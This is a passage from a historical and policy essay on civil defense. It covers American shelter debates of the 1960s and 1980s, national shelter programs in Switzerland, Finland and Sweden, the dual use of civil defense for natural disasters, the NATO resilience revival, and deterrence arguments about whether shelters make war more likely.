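In August 1961 a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his new shelter to keep out the neighbors, and that he would use tear gas to drive them out if they got in first. A civil defense official in Riverside County, California, advised residents to pack pistols against refugees from Los Angeles. *Time* covered the subject under the headline "Gun Thy Neighbor?"

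L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics at Georgetown University, defended the armed shelter owner in the magazine *America*. He argued that Christians have a right to use force to defend a shelter that is keeping them alive, and that giving up one's place to a neighbor would be heroic but was not a duty. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called this "utterly immoral" and said that the kind of man the country would most need after a war was the least likely to dig a private hole with no room for anyone else. Most of the prominent clergy who spoke up agreed with Dun. Shelter contractors reported that nearly all their customers wanted the work kept secret, and a Milwaukee firm advertised unmarked trucks.

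American Heritage seems to overstate the clergy's influence when it credits them with ending the shelter boom, because there was hardly any boom in building. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials distributed 260,000 copies of the shelter booklet, but by November 19 only 19 people had applied for a permit. Elk Grove Village, Illinois, was eager to build in August, but the crawl spaces under its houses were too low and the ground was too wet to dig. Three months later it had no new shelters. Bishop Dun did not speak out until October 13. The moral argument may well have shamed people who were still undecided, but price, practical problems and distrust of the sellers were already keeping most families from buying.

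### Three objections that were easily confused

Critics of civil defense made three claims: that it would not work, that it was unfair and that it made war more acceptable. They often moved between these claims in a single argument, although each has to be tested against different evidence.

Many people who said that shelters would not work meant only that shelters would not save them personally. A resident of Omaha asked why he should worry about war when "we're all going to be dead in the first five minutes". He had a point, since the headquarters of the American bomber force was just outside his city, but a shelter in rural Nebraska might still have been useful. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that critics concluded the whole country was doomed because their own chances were poor, and that they assumed the worst possible attack would hit every target. It answered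 that many can be saved "even if not all can be saved". According to Mast, most of the public agreed that shelters would save some lives.

The evidence on this claim, discussed earlier, includes measurements of radiation shielding, the survivors in Nagasaki's tunnels and the lack of estimates for fire. Scientists who attacked home shelters in late 1961 focused on fire. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, said that a 50-megaton bomb could start a firestorm 100 miles across and turn every shelter inside it into a firetrap. This was a serious objection to shelters near cities, but a weak one to shelters hundreds of miles downwind, where fallout would be the main danger.

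Access to private shelters was unfair because a family needed a basement or a yard, and money or credit, which most tenants and many poor families lacked. Bishop points out that discrimination by lenders and estate agents had also kept Black families out of many suburbs where a shelter was practical. City dwellers near likely targets also needed protection from blast, which cost far more. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith told Kennedy that the program would save Republicans in the suburbs and sacrifice Democrats in the cities.

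The 1963 survey included only 31 shelter owners, too few to show how unequal ownership was. It found shelters among 2.6 percent of homeowners and 1.5 percent of renters, and among 2.1 percent of white and 2.4 percent of Black respondents, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Prices and housing still make a good case that private shelters were unfair. That objection is to making families buy their own protection, and a government can meet it by paying for public shelters. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger Jr. told him in November 1961 that the question of private shelters had "turned ugly", and the administration moved toward community shelters. The national survey then found most of its spaces in city centers, so apartment dwellers gained more places than suburban families did, though in buildings more likely to be hit.

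The claim that civil defense makes war acceptable inspired the most persistent protests. In the annual Operation Alert drills, the government simulated a nuclear attack on the whole country, and in some cities people had to take cover when the sirens sounded. From 1955, pacifists in New York stayed outdoors and went to jail for it. In 1959 two mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, began their own protest, then organized other parents through playgrounds and schools. The historian Lawrence Wittner estimates that about 2,000 people across the city refused to take cover in 1960. Many brought children, tricycles and playpens, which the police did not want to remove. Estimates of the main crowd, at City Hall Park, range from about 500 to 1,000. The government held the last of these drills in 1961.

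Other people quietly ignored the drills. In 1961 a civil defense warden at Rockefeller Center told office workers on several floors to keep working during the drill but stay away from the windows so that nobody would notice. Robey found that government employees in Washington also had a poor record of taking part. The drills therefore gave planners a useful warning that people might not cooperate, whether or not the protesters were right about war.

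Shelters could be useless and still encourage war, because people can take risks when they rely on protection that does not work. But the claim that shelters encourage war needs evidence about how people behave, which facts about concrete and radiation can't provide. Some supporters in 1961 hoped that shelters would let the United States "get tough" with the Soviet Union. The effect on the general public seems to have been closer to the opposite. Kennedy's talk of shelters frightened people because it made war seem real, and Cline's neighbors accused him of warmongering for displaying a shelter. Public opinion can't settle whether shelters would have made leaders bolder or provoked the Soviet Union.

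### The towns that refused to plan

Crisis relocation revived all of these arguments twenty years later. Blanchard traces the program to 1975, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to be able to evacuate American cities, both to match a Soviet evacuation and to save lives if an attack seemed close. The planning attracted little attention until President Reagan's larger budget and harsher language about the Soviet Union made people ask what the plans were for. In an interview published in January 1982, Pentagon official T. K. Jones said that people could dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile three feet of earth on top, and that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels. The advice had some engineering basis, since three feet of earth stops nearly all gamma rays, but the remark made the whole program sound ridiculous.

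The federal government needed cities and counties to write the detailed plans, but many declined. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were supposed to go to Greenfield, a small town in the west of the state. The city refused to take part in 1981. Its council instead told residents in a booklet that the only real protection was to prevent nuclear war. By the mid-1980s, more than a hundred cities and counties had refused. Doctors' groups supported their refusal, arguing that medicine could do little for survivors and that planning for them gave false comfort.

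Opponents in Washington said the program would be useless and that it was an attempt to "make nuclear troops out of the citizenry". A council could refuse for either reason, so the number of refusals is poor evidence that the plans would have failed. The refusals do show that the program depended on the consent of local governments, and that a minority of them could leave large gaps in it.

### Britain's "Protect and Survive"

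The British government planned instead to keep people at home. In the 1970s it prepared a booklet called *Protect and Survive*, meant for every household in the last weeks before a war. Press interest led the government to put it on sale in May 1980 for 50 pence. The booklet told readers to choose a room far from the roof and outside walls, and to build an "inner refuge" in it by leaning doors against a wall and covering them with bags of earth or sand. It also told them to store food and water for 14 days and whitewash the windows to reflect heat. If somebody died, they were to move the body to another room and label it.

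The historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, arguing that such advice prepared people's minds for a war they should be preventing. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from about 4,000 members in 1979 to around 100,000 by 1984, although the planned arrival of American cruise missiles probably contributed more to this growth than the booklet did. Dozens of councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones. In 1982 the government called off a national civil defense exercise, Hard Rock, after about twenty county authorities refused to take part. The government responded with regulations that required councils to plan for civil defense.

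In *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War* (1983), the British Medical Association concluded that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties of a single one-megaton bomb on a British city. It also judged that the Home Office, the ministry that produced the booklet, had underestimated how many people an attack would kill and injure.

The ridicule mostly overlooked the inner refuge's purpose, which was to protect people from fallout. The doors only held up the earth, and nine inches of packed earth cuts gamma rays to roughly a sixth. For a family far from any explosion, this could make a deadly dose survivable. But the booklet gave the same advice to everyone, including people in London and other obvious targets, where sandbags indoors would not have helped much against blast or fire. It also didn't convincingly explain what people would eat, or who would treat them, after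 the 14 days. The doctors were right that hospitals would not have enough beds, but that was no reason to let more people be irradiated.

### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". An organization uses them to persuade others, and often itself, that it can control something it has no real means of controlling. The planners need not be lying. Clarke argues that they usually make an unfamiliar disaster look manageable by likening it to a familiar one. His examples include civil defense, the oil industry's plans for handling a huge spill in Alaska before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island.

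Crisis relocation fits much of this description. Planners drew on hurricane evacuations, in which people leave one region for a few days and the rest of the country helps. But they proposed to move more than half the population at once, for an unknown time, into towns that might also be under fallout. No one had rehearsed anything like it, and FEMA had put off planning for the big cities. In 1982 a Postal Service official told Congress about arrangements for forwarding mail to survivors.

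However, inexperience alone doesn't make a plan a fantasy, since governments can prepare for disasters that haven't happened yet. Planners also reasonably replied that a poor plan might still save tens of millions of people, and that many would leave the cities anyway. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant supports the second point. The governor of Pennsylvania advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but about 144,000 people left the surrounding area. If people are going to flee anyway, it helps to work out in advance which roads they should take and where they can find fuel.

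The reply works better for shelters than for evacuation, because each shelter protects the people inside it whether or not the next town has one. A family caught halfway through an evacuation may be on a crowded road in a car that hardly stops gamma rays, and would have been safer in its own basement. Those who arrived would still need shelter from fallout. Moving a small town away from a missile base with days of warning was a modest job, and a partial plan could plausibly have saved lives. Clarke's description seems fair for New York or Los Angeles, because FEMA was promising a result without the finished plans, stocked shelters or local cooperation to produce it.

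## Shelter programs and emergency services that lasted

In the early 1980s, when American towns were refusing to plan for evacuation, Switzerland already had shelter places for most of its people. Switzerland and Finland are still adding shelters, under building rules that make property owners pay for them. The United States kept its civil defense organization going by letting it work on floods and storms, which preserved sirens, command posts and trained staff, but very little shelter.

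### The Swiss building rule

A Swiss federal law of October 4, 1963 required a shelter in every new dwelling, which the owner has to build, equip and maintain. Owners who don't build one pay a fee for each missing place, and the money goes toward public shelters and renovation. The fee used to be 400 to 800 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*, and is now 1,400 francs (about €1,530). The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (2025) based the increase on the rise in what a shelter adds to the cost of a building, so the fee is a fair guide to what a place costs.

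At the end of 2022, Switzerland had 9.3 million shelter places for 8.7 million residents, or 107 percent coverage, Swissinfo reported. In 2006 it had 8.6 million places and 114 percent coverage, according to an earlier Swissinfo survey. The country added about 700,000 places in those 16 years, but its population grew faster. The canton of Bern has more places than people, while Geneva has enough for only 76 percent of its residents.

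Replacing all of Switzerland's protective structures would cost more than 12 billion francs, or about 1.4 percent of one year's GDP, according to a government consultation paper on the website Demokratis. Spread over the program's 60 years, that comes to 200 million francs a year, or less than 30 francs per resident, and very little of it appears in the federal budget. The federal government pays for protected command posts and rescue facilities, and planned to raise that spending from 9 million francs a year to 14 or 15 million from 2027, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars*. For residents' shelters, the cantons can draw on about 880 million francs of accumulated fees. At 1,400 francs each, this would pay for about 630,000 new places, though the authorities want to use much of the money to renovate public shelters more than 40 years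 old.

A typical private Swiss shelter is a reinforced concrete room in the basement for five to fifty people, with a blast door, an emergency exit and a ventilation system that filters out gas and radioactive dust. In peacetime owners use these rooms for storage, wine and parties, which is allowed as long as they don't alter the walls, doors or ventilation. The authorities inspect each shelter at least every ten years, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*.

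Most of the shelters are not ready for immediate use. Owners have five days to clear them out and set up bunk beds and dry toilets, which some older shelters still lack. Ventilation systems wear out after about 40 years, and the authorities are phasing out many of the smallest shelters instead of replacing the equipment. The law also allows a resident's shelter to be up to a 30-minute walk away, or 60 minutes in the mountains.

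These rules suit fallout and a crisis that builds up over weeks, but they suit a missile attack much less well unless the government has already given the order to prepare. Swiss planners originally planned for stays of up to two weeks, but now expect people to go in and out for a few hours or days at a time, as people do in Ukraine and Israel. Shelters used this way have to be close by and empty. Most Swiss shelters are close by, in the basements of the buildings where people live, so the main obstacle is probably the furniture stored in them.

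The largest shelter, the Sonnenberg road tunnel in Lucerne, was the least practical. It opened in 1976 with 20,000 places, a hospital and doors 1.5 meters thick, but crews had trouble closing the doors in a 1987 rehearsal. The tunnel housed people from a flooded valley in 1999, according to Swiss Federalism's *Fallout shelters and emergency management in Switzerland*. In 2006 the authorities reduced it to about 2,000 places.

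### Finland and Sweden

Finnish law requires a shelter in new apartment and office buildings with a floor area of at least 1,200 square meters. The owner pays for it and must have the equipment serviced and inspected at least every ten years. Finland had about 3.4 million shelter places in 2006, enough for about 70 percent of its people, and now has about 4.8 million. Some of the increase may come from better counting. In Helsinki, large shelters cut into the bedrock serve as swimming pools, sports halls, playgrounds and car parks. These uses pay for some of the upkeep, and people notice quickly if the lights or ventilation fail.

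Sweden had a larger program than Finland, with 7.2 million shelter places in 2006, but it had stopped building shelters in 2002. For much of the later Cold War, the Swedish state repaid builders for the extra cost of a shelter, so when the government decided war had become unlikely, it could save money by ending construction. Owners must still maintain existing shelters, and the state inspects some, but many have old filters and ventilation that need replacing.

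| Country | Shelter places | Share of residents | Who pays for new shelters | Time allowed to make them ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9.3 million | 107% | Property owners | 5 days |
| Finland | 4.8 million | about 86% | Property owners | 3 days |
| Sweden | about 7 million | about 66% | The state, until construction stopped in 2002 | 2 days |

Both countries are now restoring old shelters, but Sweden has more to do because its population has grown by more than 1.5 million since 2002 and it has added almost no shelter places in that time.

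### Why a rule can outlast a budget

American civil defense needed Congress to approve its funding every year. If a program has a 90 percent chance of getting enough money in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of going 40 years without a serious cut is 0.9 to the power 40, or about 1.5 percent. A building rule, by contrast, stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it.

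Switzerland's existing shelters have remained in place through twenty years of political changes to the duty to build them. A member of parliament proposed abolishing the duty in 2005, and the government considered doing so in 2010. In 2011 parliament voted to keep the shelters, as WNYC's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* recounts. The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan that year may have contributed to the decision. From 2012 the duty applied only to larger buildings in places that were short of shelter. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government tightened it again. Under rules that took effect in 2026, extensions and conversions count as new buildings, and cantons with a shortage can require shelters in residential buildings with fewer than 38 rooms.

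The rule also includes the cost in the price of a new home, where few people notice it. A builder who is already digging a foundation and pouring concrete can add a shelter fairly cheaply. For a family of four it adds about 5,600 francs to a price that can easily reach a million. The family doesn't have to think war is likely, compare contractors or worry about what the neighbors will say, all of which discouraged Americans from building shelters in 1961.

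A rule requiring shelters in new buildings puts the cost on people who buy or rent new homes, including many who would rather have kept the money. Protection also spreads slowly, as Israel has found with its protected rooms. If 1.5 percent of the population moves into new buildings with shelters each year, only 30 percent will have a shelter place after 20 years. Such a rule is therefore a poor response to a threat expected within five years.

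A Swiss-style law requiring shelters in new homes might have worked reasonably well for the United States in the Cold War. About half of the American homes standing in 1990 had been built since 1960, so a rule passed in 1963 could have covered a large share of the population by the time the Soviet Union collapsed. In official calculations from 1971, sheltering 54 percent of people saved more than half of the lives that could be saved. However, many American houses have no basement, and states and cities set most building codes, so Congress could not simply have copied the Swiss law.

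### Neutrality, geography and trust

Other explanations for these programs are that the countries were neutral, exposed or unusually trusting. Neutrality gave Switzerland, Sweden and Finland a good reason to want shelters, because they had no nuclear weapons and no formal promise of protection from a nuclear-armed country. They could also hope that most of the bombs would fall elsewhere, which made fallout a larger part of the danger, and shelters protect best against fallout. But Ireland and Austria were also neutral and built far less, while Norway, a founding member of NATO, required shelters in large new buildings until 1998.

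Geography explains Finland's shelter building better than Switzerland's. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia and fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, so it's not surprising that Finns kept building. But Sweden stopped building shelters and Switzerland didn't, even though Sweden is much closer to Russia. Poland is at least as exposed as Finland, and Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* describes its military buildup as perhaps the most ambitious in the Western world. Yet Poland has shelter for only 28,000 people.

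The effect of trust in government is harder to assess. Trust probably makes people more willing to accept a rule that adds to the price of their homes, and Finland tries to build it by inviting business leaders, journalists and politicians to national defense courses every year. But Sweden is also among the most trusting countries in the world. In the United States, 90 percent of people approved of public shelters in 1963 and Congress still didn't pay for them, so a lack of popular support can't have been the main problem there.

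The comparison between Sweden and Switzerland is the best evidence that it matters who pays. Both were rich, neutral countries with high shelter coverage, and both saw the threat recede in the 1990s. The Swedish government could save money by ending construction, while the Swiss government would have saved almost nothing. But these are only two countries, and the Swiss building industry and local authorities also had an interest in continuing. I would read the rival explanations differently if the Swiss had repealed their rule in 2011, which they came fairly close to doing.

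### Dual use in the United States

American states began using civil defense for ordinary disasters long before the federal government made it a policy. Roberts reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed it by 1955. Federal officials became interested around 1970, when the civil defense budget request had fallen to $73.8 million, the lowest request up to then. John Davis, the program's director, looked for a role that Congress and the White House might support, and found one in helping towns prepare for local disasters.

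In 1972 the new Defense Civil Preparedness Agency formally adopted dual use. It put off marking and stocking shelters until a crisis because it decided that neither fit the policy. Blanchard notes that federal auditors had recommended almost the opposite a few months earlier, calling for a better fallout shelter system and hardly mentioning natural disasters.

President Ford's budget office reversed the policy when it prepared the 1977 budget. It sharply cut the $124 million that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had requested and allowed federal aid to be used only to prepare for an attack. Governors had come to depend on the money for floods and storms, and the reversal strengthened their demand for a single agency to handle every kind of emergency. In 1979 President Carter created FEMA by merging five agencies.

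Congress gave dual use limited approval in 1980, and in December 1981 it amended the definition of civil defense to include peacetime disasters. States could spend civil defense money on these disasters as long as this did "not detract from attack-related civil defense preparedness".

From the 1984 budget onward, FEMA organized its work around tasks common to most emergencies, such as warning, communications, evacuation, shelter, medical care, and food and water. It called this the Integrated Emergency Management System. The 205 state planners on federal salaries were now to help towns write evacuation plans for any hazard that gave enough warning. Engineers who had surveyed buildings for fallout protection also began to look for protection against hurricanes and tornadoes, and radiation specialists prepared for accidents at nuclear power plants.

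### Fires, floods and tornado sirens

Roberts argues that American civil defense strengthened local emergency services because the federal government left so much of it to states and cities. Local people ran the national program and could adapt it to the dangers they faced. He thinks the federal shelter program's failure may even have helped, by leaving the important decisions to states and cities. He contrasts this with homeland security grants after 2001, whose detailed federal conditions led to purchases such as a $256,643 armored truck for the police in Fargo, North Dakota.

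His examples are mixed. When a fire destroyed hundreds of homes in the Bel-Air district of Los Angeles in the early 1960s, the city ran its response from civil defense command posts, and civil defense staff knew how to apply for federal cleanup money. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans and St. Bernard Parish, driving 30,000 of the parish's 40,000 people from their homes. Civil defense officials opened shelters in schools and gymnasiums for tens of thousands of people, but power and telephones in New Orleans failed two hours into the storm. The physicist Edward Teller, a prominent supporter of civil defense, said a faster evacuation would have saved lives. The city's civil defense director replied that people had received adequate warning.

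Portland, Oregon, had one of the best-equipped programs in the country. In 1956 it became the first American city to build a second government operations center outside the city. A storm in October 1962 killed 40 people, and critics found that civil defense had handled warning and communications badly. The city council abolished the program the next year. After the program ended, fire and police services took over its underground command center and evacuation plans.

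These cases show that local services used what civil defense had built, but not how much difference it made, because Roberts does not compare similar disasters in places with and without a strong program. He points out that Betsy killed at least 75 people, far fewer than Hurricane Katrina did forty years later, but the storms and levee failures were too different for the comparison to be good evidence about civil defense.

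Warning systems are probably the clearest success. Towns installed sirens for air raids and then used them for tornadoes. In June 1966, sirens and broadcasters warned people in Topeka, Kansas, of a tornado that destroyed about 800 homes but killed fewer than 20 people. The government set up the Emergency Broadcast System in 1963 so that the president could address the country during an attack. No president ever used it for that, but local officials and broadcasters used it more than 20,000 times between 1976 and 1996, mostly for severe weather and other local emergencies. Nobody can say how many lives these warnings saved, but the Ukrainian evidence suggests that people who respond to a warning can greatly reduce their risk. A system used every week is also much more likely to work during an attack than one left idle for thirty years.

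### Did dual use starve attack preparedness?

The main objection to dual use is that preparing for frequent disasters crowds out preparing for rare ones. Blanchard reports that in the 1970s many local directors became interested only in natural disasters, and that federal officials were lax about checking whether what they funded would be of any use in a nuclear attack. Lucie follows this shift to its end at FEMA, which before its 1993 reorganization had 1,019 employees in a directorate that worked mainly on civil defense and wartime mobilization. Two years later FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, reported that the agency had assigned 4.5 positions to preparing the nation's resources for a national security emergency.

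However, attack preparedness had already withered under President Johnson, before dual use became policy. It did not recover when the budget office insisted on it. In 1977, the only year when federal aid was for attack preparedness alone, the budget fell by 6 percent after inflation. Witt's reorganization came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Sweden and Germany were also losing interest in civil defense. An American program devoted entirely to nuclear war seems unlikely to have survived the 1990s.

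The objection is stronger when applied to which capabilities dual use preserved. Sirens, radios, command centers and planners were useful every year, so they had defenders in every state. Fallout shelters and radiation meters were useful only in a nuclear war or a serious reactor accident, and far fewer people complained when they disappeared. A busy emergency office could also make a county look prepared for an attack even if the county had no usable shelter. The 1981 law was supposed to prevent this, but it would have worked only if somebody had measured attack preparedness separately and withheld money when that preparedness declined.

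Dual use therefore seems to be a good way to pay only for preparations that help in both wars and storms. The Swiss also use their shelters in peacetime, for example as wine cellars, but they don't depend on those uses to justify the cost, because the building rule ensures that blast doors are paid for regardless.

### The revival since 2022

During the Cold War, governments controlled many of the railways, ports and power grids that armies would need. Afterward, they invested less and relied more on private companies, which NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* gives as part of the reason civil preparedness declined.

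In 2016 NATO adopted seven baseline requirements, which cover continuity of government, energy, communications, transport, food and water, mass casualties and large movements of people. It first published them on September 17, 2026, as its *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026) announced. Pringle (2026) reports in *Amid worldwide doomsday prepping, NATO publicly shared its resilience requirements* that members should have, among other things, a physically protected crisis management center, a database of civil and military medical capacity, stocks of blood and medicines, and enough food and water to last through a long crisis. These requirements resemble FEMA's list of common tasks from the 1980s. Nearly all of them would also help in an earthquake or an epidemic, and none requires members to build shelters.

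On paper, the requirements have more money behind them than American civil defense ever had. In 2025 NATO members agreed to spend up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year on resilience and other security-related purposes by 2035. They reported their resilience spending for the first time at the Ankara summit in July 2026, according to Eurelectric's *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (2026). For the United States, 1.5 percent of GDP is more than $450 billion a year. That probably includes a good deal of spending on roads, ports and networks that would have happened anyway. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sustainability for resilience* calls the definition of what counts "opaque", and until it is clearer, the total will be a poor measure of how well anyone is protected.

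In August 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed rebuilding US civil defense around a national "total defense" plan, in which the armed forces, government, companies and citizens share responsibility. They want a single federal structure with its own leadership, and regular exercises with political leaders to prepare for long emergencies. Their best evidence is Hurricane Helene, which struck six states in September 2024. Each state ran its own response, the arrangements for sharing people and equipment could not handle so many competing requests, and state and local agencies struggled to operate around the clock. Practice on ordinary disasters does not prepare anyone for an attack that leaves no unaffected states to send help.

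Brookings makes similar proposals, including a resilience office in the White House and a resilience officer in every state. It acknowledges that Finland and Poland are smaller and more cohesive than the United States, and it prefers rewarding states and companies for good preparation over imposing uniform mandates. Rewards would probably be easier to get through Congress. But most of them would be grants and cost-sharing contracts that need new money every year, and that kind of funding proved unreliable over four decades of American civil defense.

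## Whether protection makes conflict more likely

European governments that are restoring their shelters hope to make an attack less tempting. During the Cold War, however, many strategists expected shelters in a country with nuclear weapons to make war more likely. If they were right, a shelter program could save tens of millions of people in a war and still lead to more deaths on average.

### How shelters could bring on a war

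A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicide. Under mutual assured destruction, two rivals can each destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking. If one then shelters its people, it could attack the other's missiles and bombers, endure a weakened reply and keep most of its population alive. Even if its leaders do not want to do this, their threat to strike first becomes more believable.

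The rival can respond by building more weapons to restore its ability to retaliate. It may also fear that it will lose its missiles in a crisis unless it fires them first, which makes any false alarm more dangerous.

Evacuation can provoke a rival even faster. A country that empties its cities during a crisis may only want to protect people, but an attacker would do the same in the days before a war. The rival then has a reason to attack before the evacuation is complete. The National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, a draft from President Carter's review of civil defense, noted that an American attack midway through a Soviet evacuation would kill millions more people than one launched after it.

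The Soviet Union had some grounds to be suspicious of American plans, since the Pentagon treated shelters and strikes on Soviet missiles as parts of the same effort to limit damage. McNamara wrote in 1966 that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat. He thought they would "almost surely" expand their own offensive forces if the United States built missile defenses.

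The argument applies only to countries that can threaten their rivals, which Switzerland could not.

### Mutual assured destruction and the 1972 treaty

*Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum from McNamara's Department of Defense, quantified assured destruction. It assumed that killing a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. If the United States could do this even after a surprise attack, that ability should deter the Soviets from launching one. The memorandum assumed that the Soviet Union wanted the same ability and expected it to respond if American defenses threatened that ability. If the United States tried to protect 80 percent or more of its people, the Soviets could defeat the attempt for substantially less than the United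 States would spend on it.

This reasoning led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, with no more than 100 launchers at a site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Each country in effect agreed to leave most of its people exposed to the other's missiles. Neither could then hope to escape retaliation, so neither needed to keep adding missiles to overcome the other's defenses.

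The treaty did not limit shelters or evacuation, and the Carter administration later failed to persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate about them. Leaving shelters out was inconsistent if all protection is destabilizing, but there was a case for treating them differently from missile defenses. Fallout shelters do not stop warheads, so the Soviet Union could still have destroyed American cities no matter how many shelters the government had stocked. McNamara praised shelters while opposing a missile defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) records his view that the Soviets could offset a missile defense for 10 to 20 percent less than it cost.

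Others drew the opposite conclusion. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, from the 1980s, criticizes officials for cutting the civil defense budget on the grounds that shelters made no sense without an effective missile defense.

An arms buildup in response to shelters would be expensive, but it need not make war more likely. McNamara expected the Soviets to respond to large American defenses with mobile missiles. These would be hard to destroy, but they would not fully restore the Soviets' ability to strike first. He also told Congress that as Soviet missiles became harder to destroy, the Soviets would feel less pressure to fire them early in a crisis. A force of accurate but vulnerable missiles would be more dangerous, because such missiles are useful mainly to whoever shoots first.

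### The replies of Kahn and Kennedy

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, made the best-known case for civil defense in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He agreed that protection makes a threat more believable, and saw this as one of its main benefits. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Kahn thought the Soviets might not believe this promise if keeping it would kill nearly everyone in the United States. In his view, a country that could evacuate and shelter its people could stand firm where it might otherwise have to give way.

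People still made the same argument two decades later. *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense* (Weinstein, 1983) reports the fear that allies would lose confidence in an American government that had to choose between sacrificing New York and letting the Soviets coerce Oslo or Bonn.

Kahn's argument works best when only one side has protection. If both sides have it, both can stand firm, and a confrontation over Berlin might escalate further than it would between two frightened governments. Kahn could reply that standing firm usually makes the other side back down, but that depends on the leaders and the crisis, and shelters don't guarantee it.

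He also replied that war might come whatever anyone did, and that a war with 20 million dead would be very different from one with 100 million dead. Kennedy's insurance argument of 1961 was similar, but Kennedy did not expect shelters to add to deterrence. According to the Carter review, the insurance argument assumes that civil defense neither strengthens nor weakens deterrence. On that assumption, the government can choose its program based on the likely damage, the chance of war and the cost, regardless of what the Soviets are doing.

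This seems right for a war that starts with a faulty radar or an unauthorized launch, since shelters do not make either more likely. It is less convincing for evacuation, because a rival could misread an evacuation and start a war by mistake.

### The break-even condition

The disagreement can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the chance of war without protection and D the number of deaths if war comes. Suppose protection cuts deaths by a share s but raises the chance of war by a share r. Expected deaths are then

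p(1 + r) × D(1 − s)

instead of p × D. Protection reduces expected deaths only if (1 + r)(1 − s) is less than 1, which means

r < s/(1 − s)

If shelters save a third of the people who would otherwise die in a war, they reduce expected deaths only if they raise the chance of war by less than half, for example from 10 percent to less than 15 percent. If they save only a tenth, the increase must be less than one ninth. If they save half, the chance of war must less than double.

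The Carter review considered a plan to evacuate American cities given one to two weeks' notice. *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* summarized the choices for Carter's national security adviser. At the midpoints of the official ranges, 50 percent of Americans would survive the immediate effects of a major war in the mid-1980s without the plan, and 75 percent would survive with it. The plan would save about 55 million more people and cost an extra $925 million over five years. Because it would halve immediate deaths in a war, it would reduce expected deaths unless it at least doubled the chance of war.

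But the Soviets might aim at the evacuees. The draft summary gives survival rates for that case too, and the table below applies the break-even condition to the middle of each range.

| Soviet targeting | Deaths without evacuation | Deaths with evacuation | Share of deaths prevented | Largest rise in the chance of war that still breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never aimed at people | 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
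| Aimed at people in either case | 67.5% | 40% | 41% | 69% |
| Aimed at people only if they evacuate | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% |

According to a reviewer's note on the draft, some of its figures come from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and are based on a much larger attack. The table is therefore only illustrative. Still, if the evacuation provokes the Soviets into changing their targets, the margin for error shrinks from a doubling of the chance of war to an increase of a quarter.

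The margin also shrinks if Soviet lives count. In the middle of the official ranges, a war would immediately kill about 110 million Americans and 40 million Soviet citizens. The American plan would save 55 million of the Americans and none of the Soviets, so total deaths would fall from 150 million to 95 million. The plan would then break even at a 58 percent rise in the chance of war instead of 100 percent. These figures leave out deaths from hunger and disease in the following months, and counting them would reduce s in every case.

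The insurance argument makes the condition easier to meet. If shelters affect only deliberate war, and deliberate war is a quarter of the total risk, then the chance of deliberate war would have to triple to raise the total risk by half. If Kahn was right that protection deters provocations, r is negative and any protection helps.

Nobody knows the value of r, however, and people disagree even about whether it is positive or negative. The 1970s are the best period to look for evidence, because for a few years many people in Washington believed that one side had a serious civil defense program and the other did not.

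### The dispute over Soviet civil defense

Leon Gouré, a specialist on Soviet civil defense at the University of Miami, argued in *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (1976) and other work that the Soviet Union was preparing seriously to survive a nuclear war. He described elaborate plans to evacuate cities within 72 hours of an order. A report from his research center, *Shelters in Soviet war survival strategy*, estimated that the cities most likely to be attacked had shelter for 50 to 60 percent of their people, and that the Soviet Union was spending about 2 billion rubles a year to build more.

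The former arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave such claims a wider audience. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 that the Soviets did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable, and pointed to their "meticulously planned civil defense", according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

T. K. Jones, a Boeing analyst who later became famous for his remark about shovels, testified to Congress in November 1976 that about half of the American arsenal would survive a Soviet first strike (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Defense Industrial Base*, 1977). But he said the blast, heat and immediate radiation from these weapons could kill unprotected people over at most 3 percent of Soviet territory. He said most Soviet city dwellers would live if the government spread them over the countryside and had them dig shelters.

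Jones also thought that Soviet industry would survive. Following Soviet manuals, his team had packed machine parts in metal chips, covered them with soil and set off 500 tons of explosive nearby. A large grinding machine survived with a dent, and a minibike buried close to the blast started when the team dug it out. Jones estimated that the Soviet Union would recover in two to four years and the United States in about twelve.

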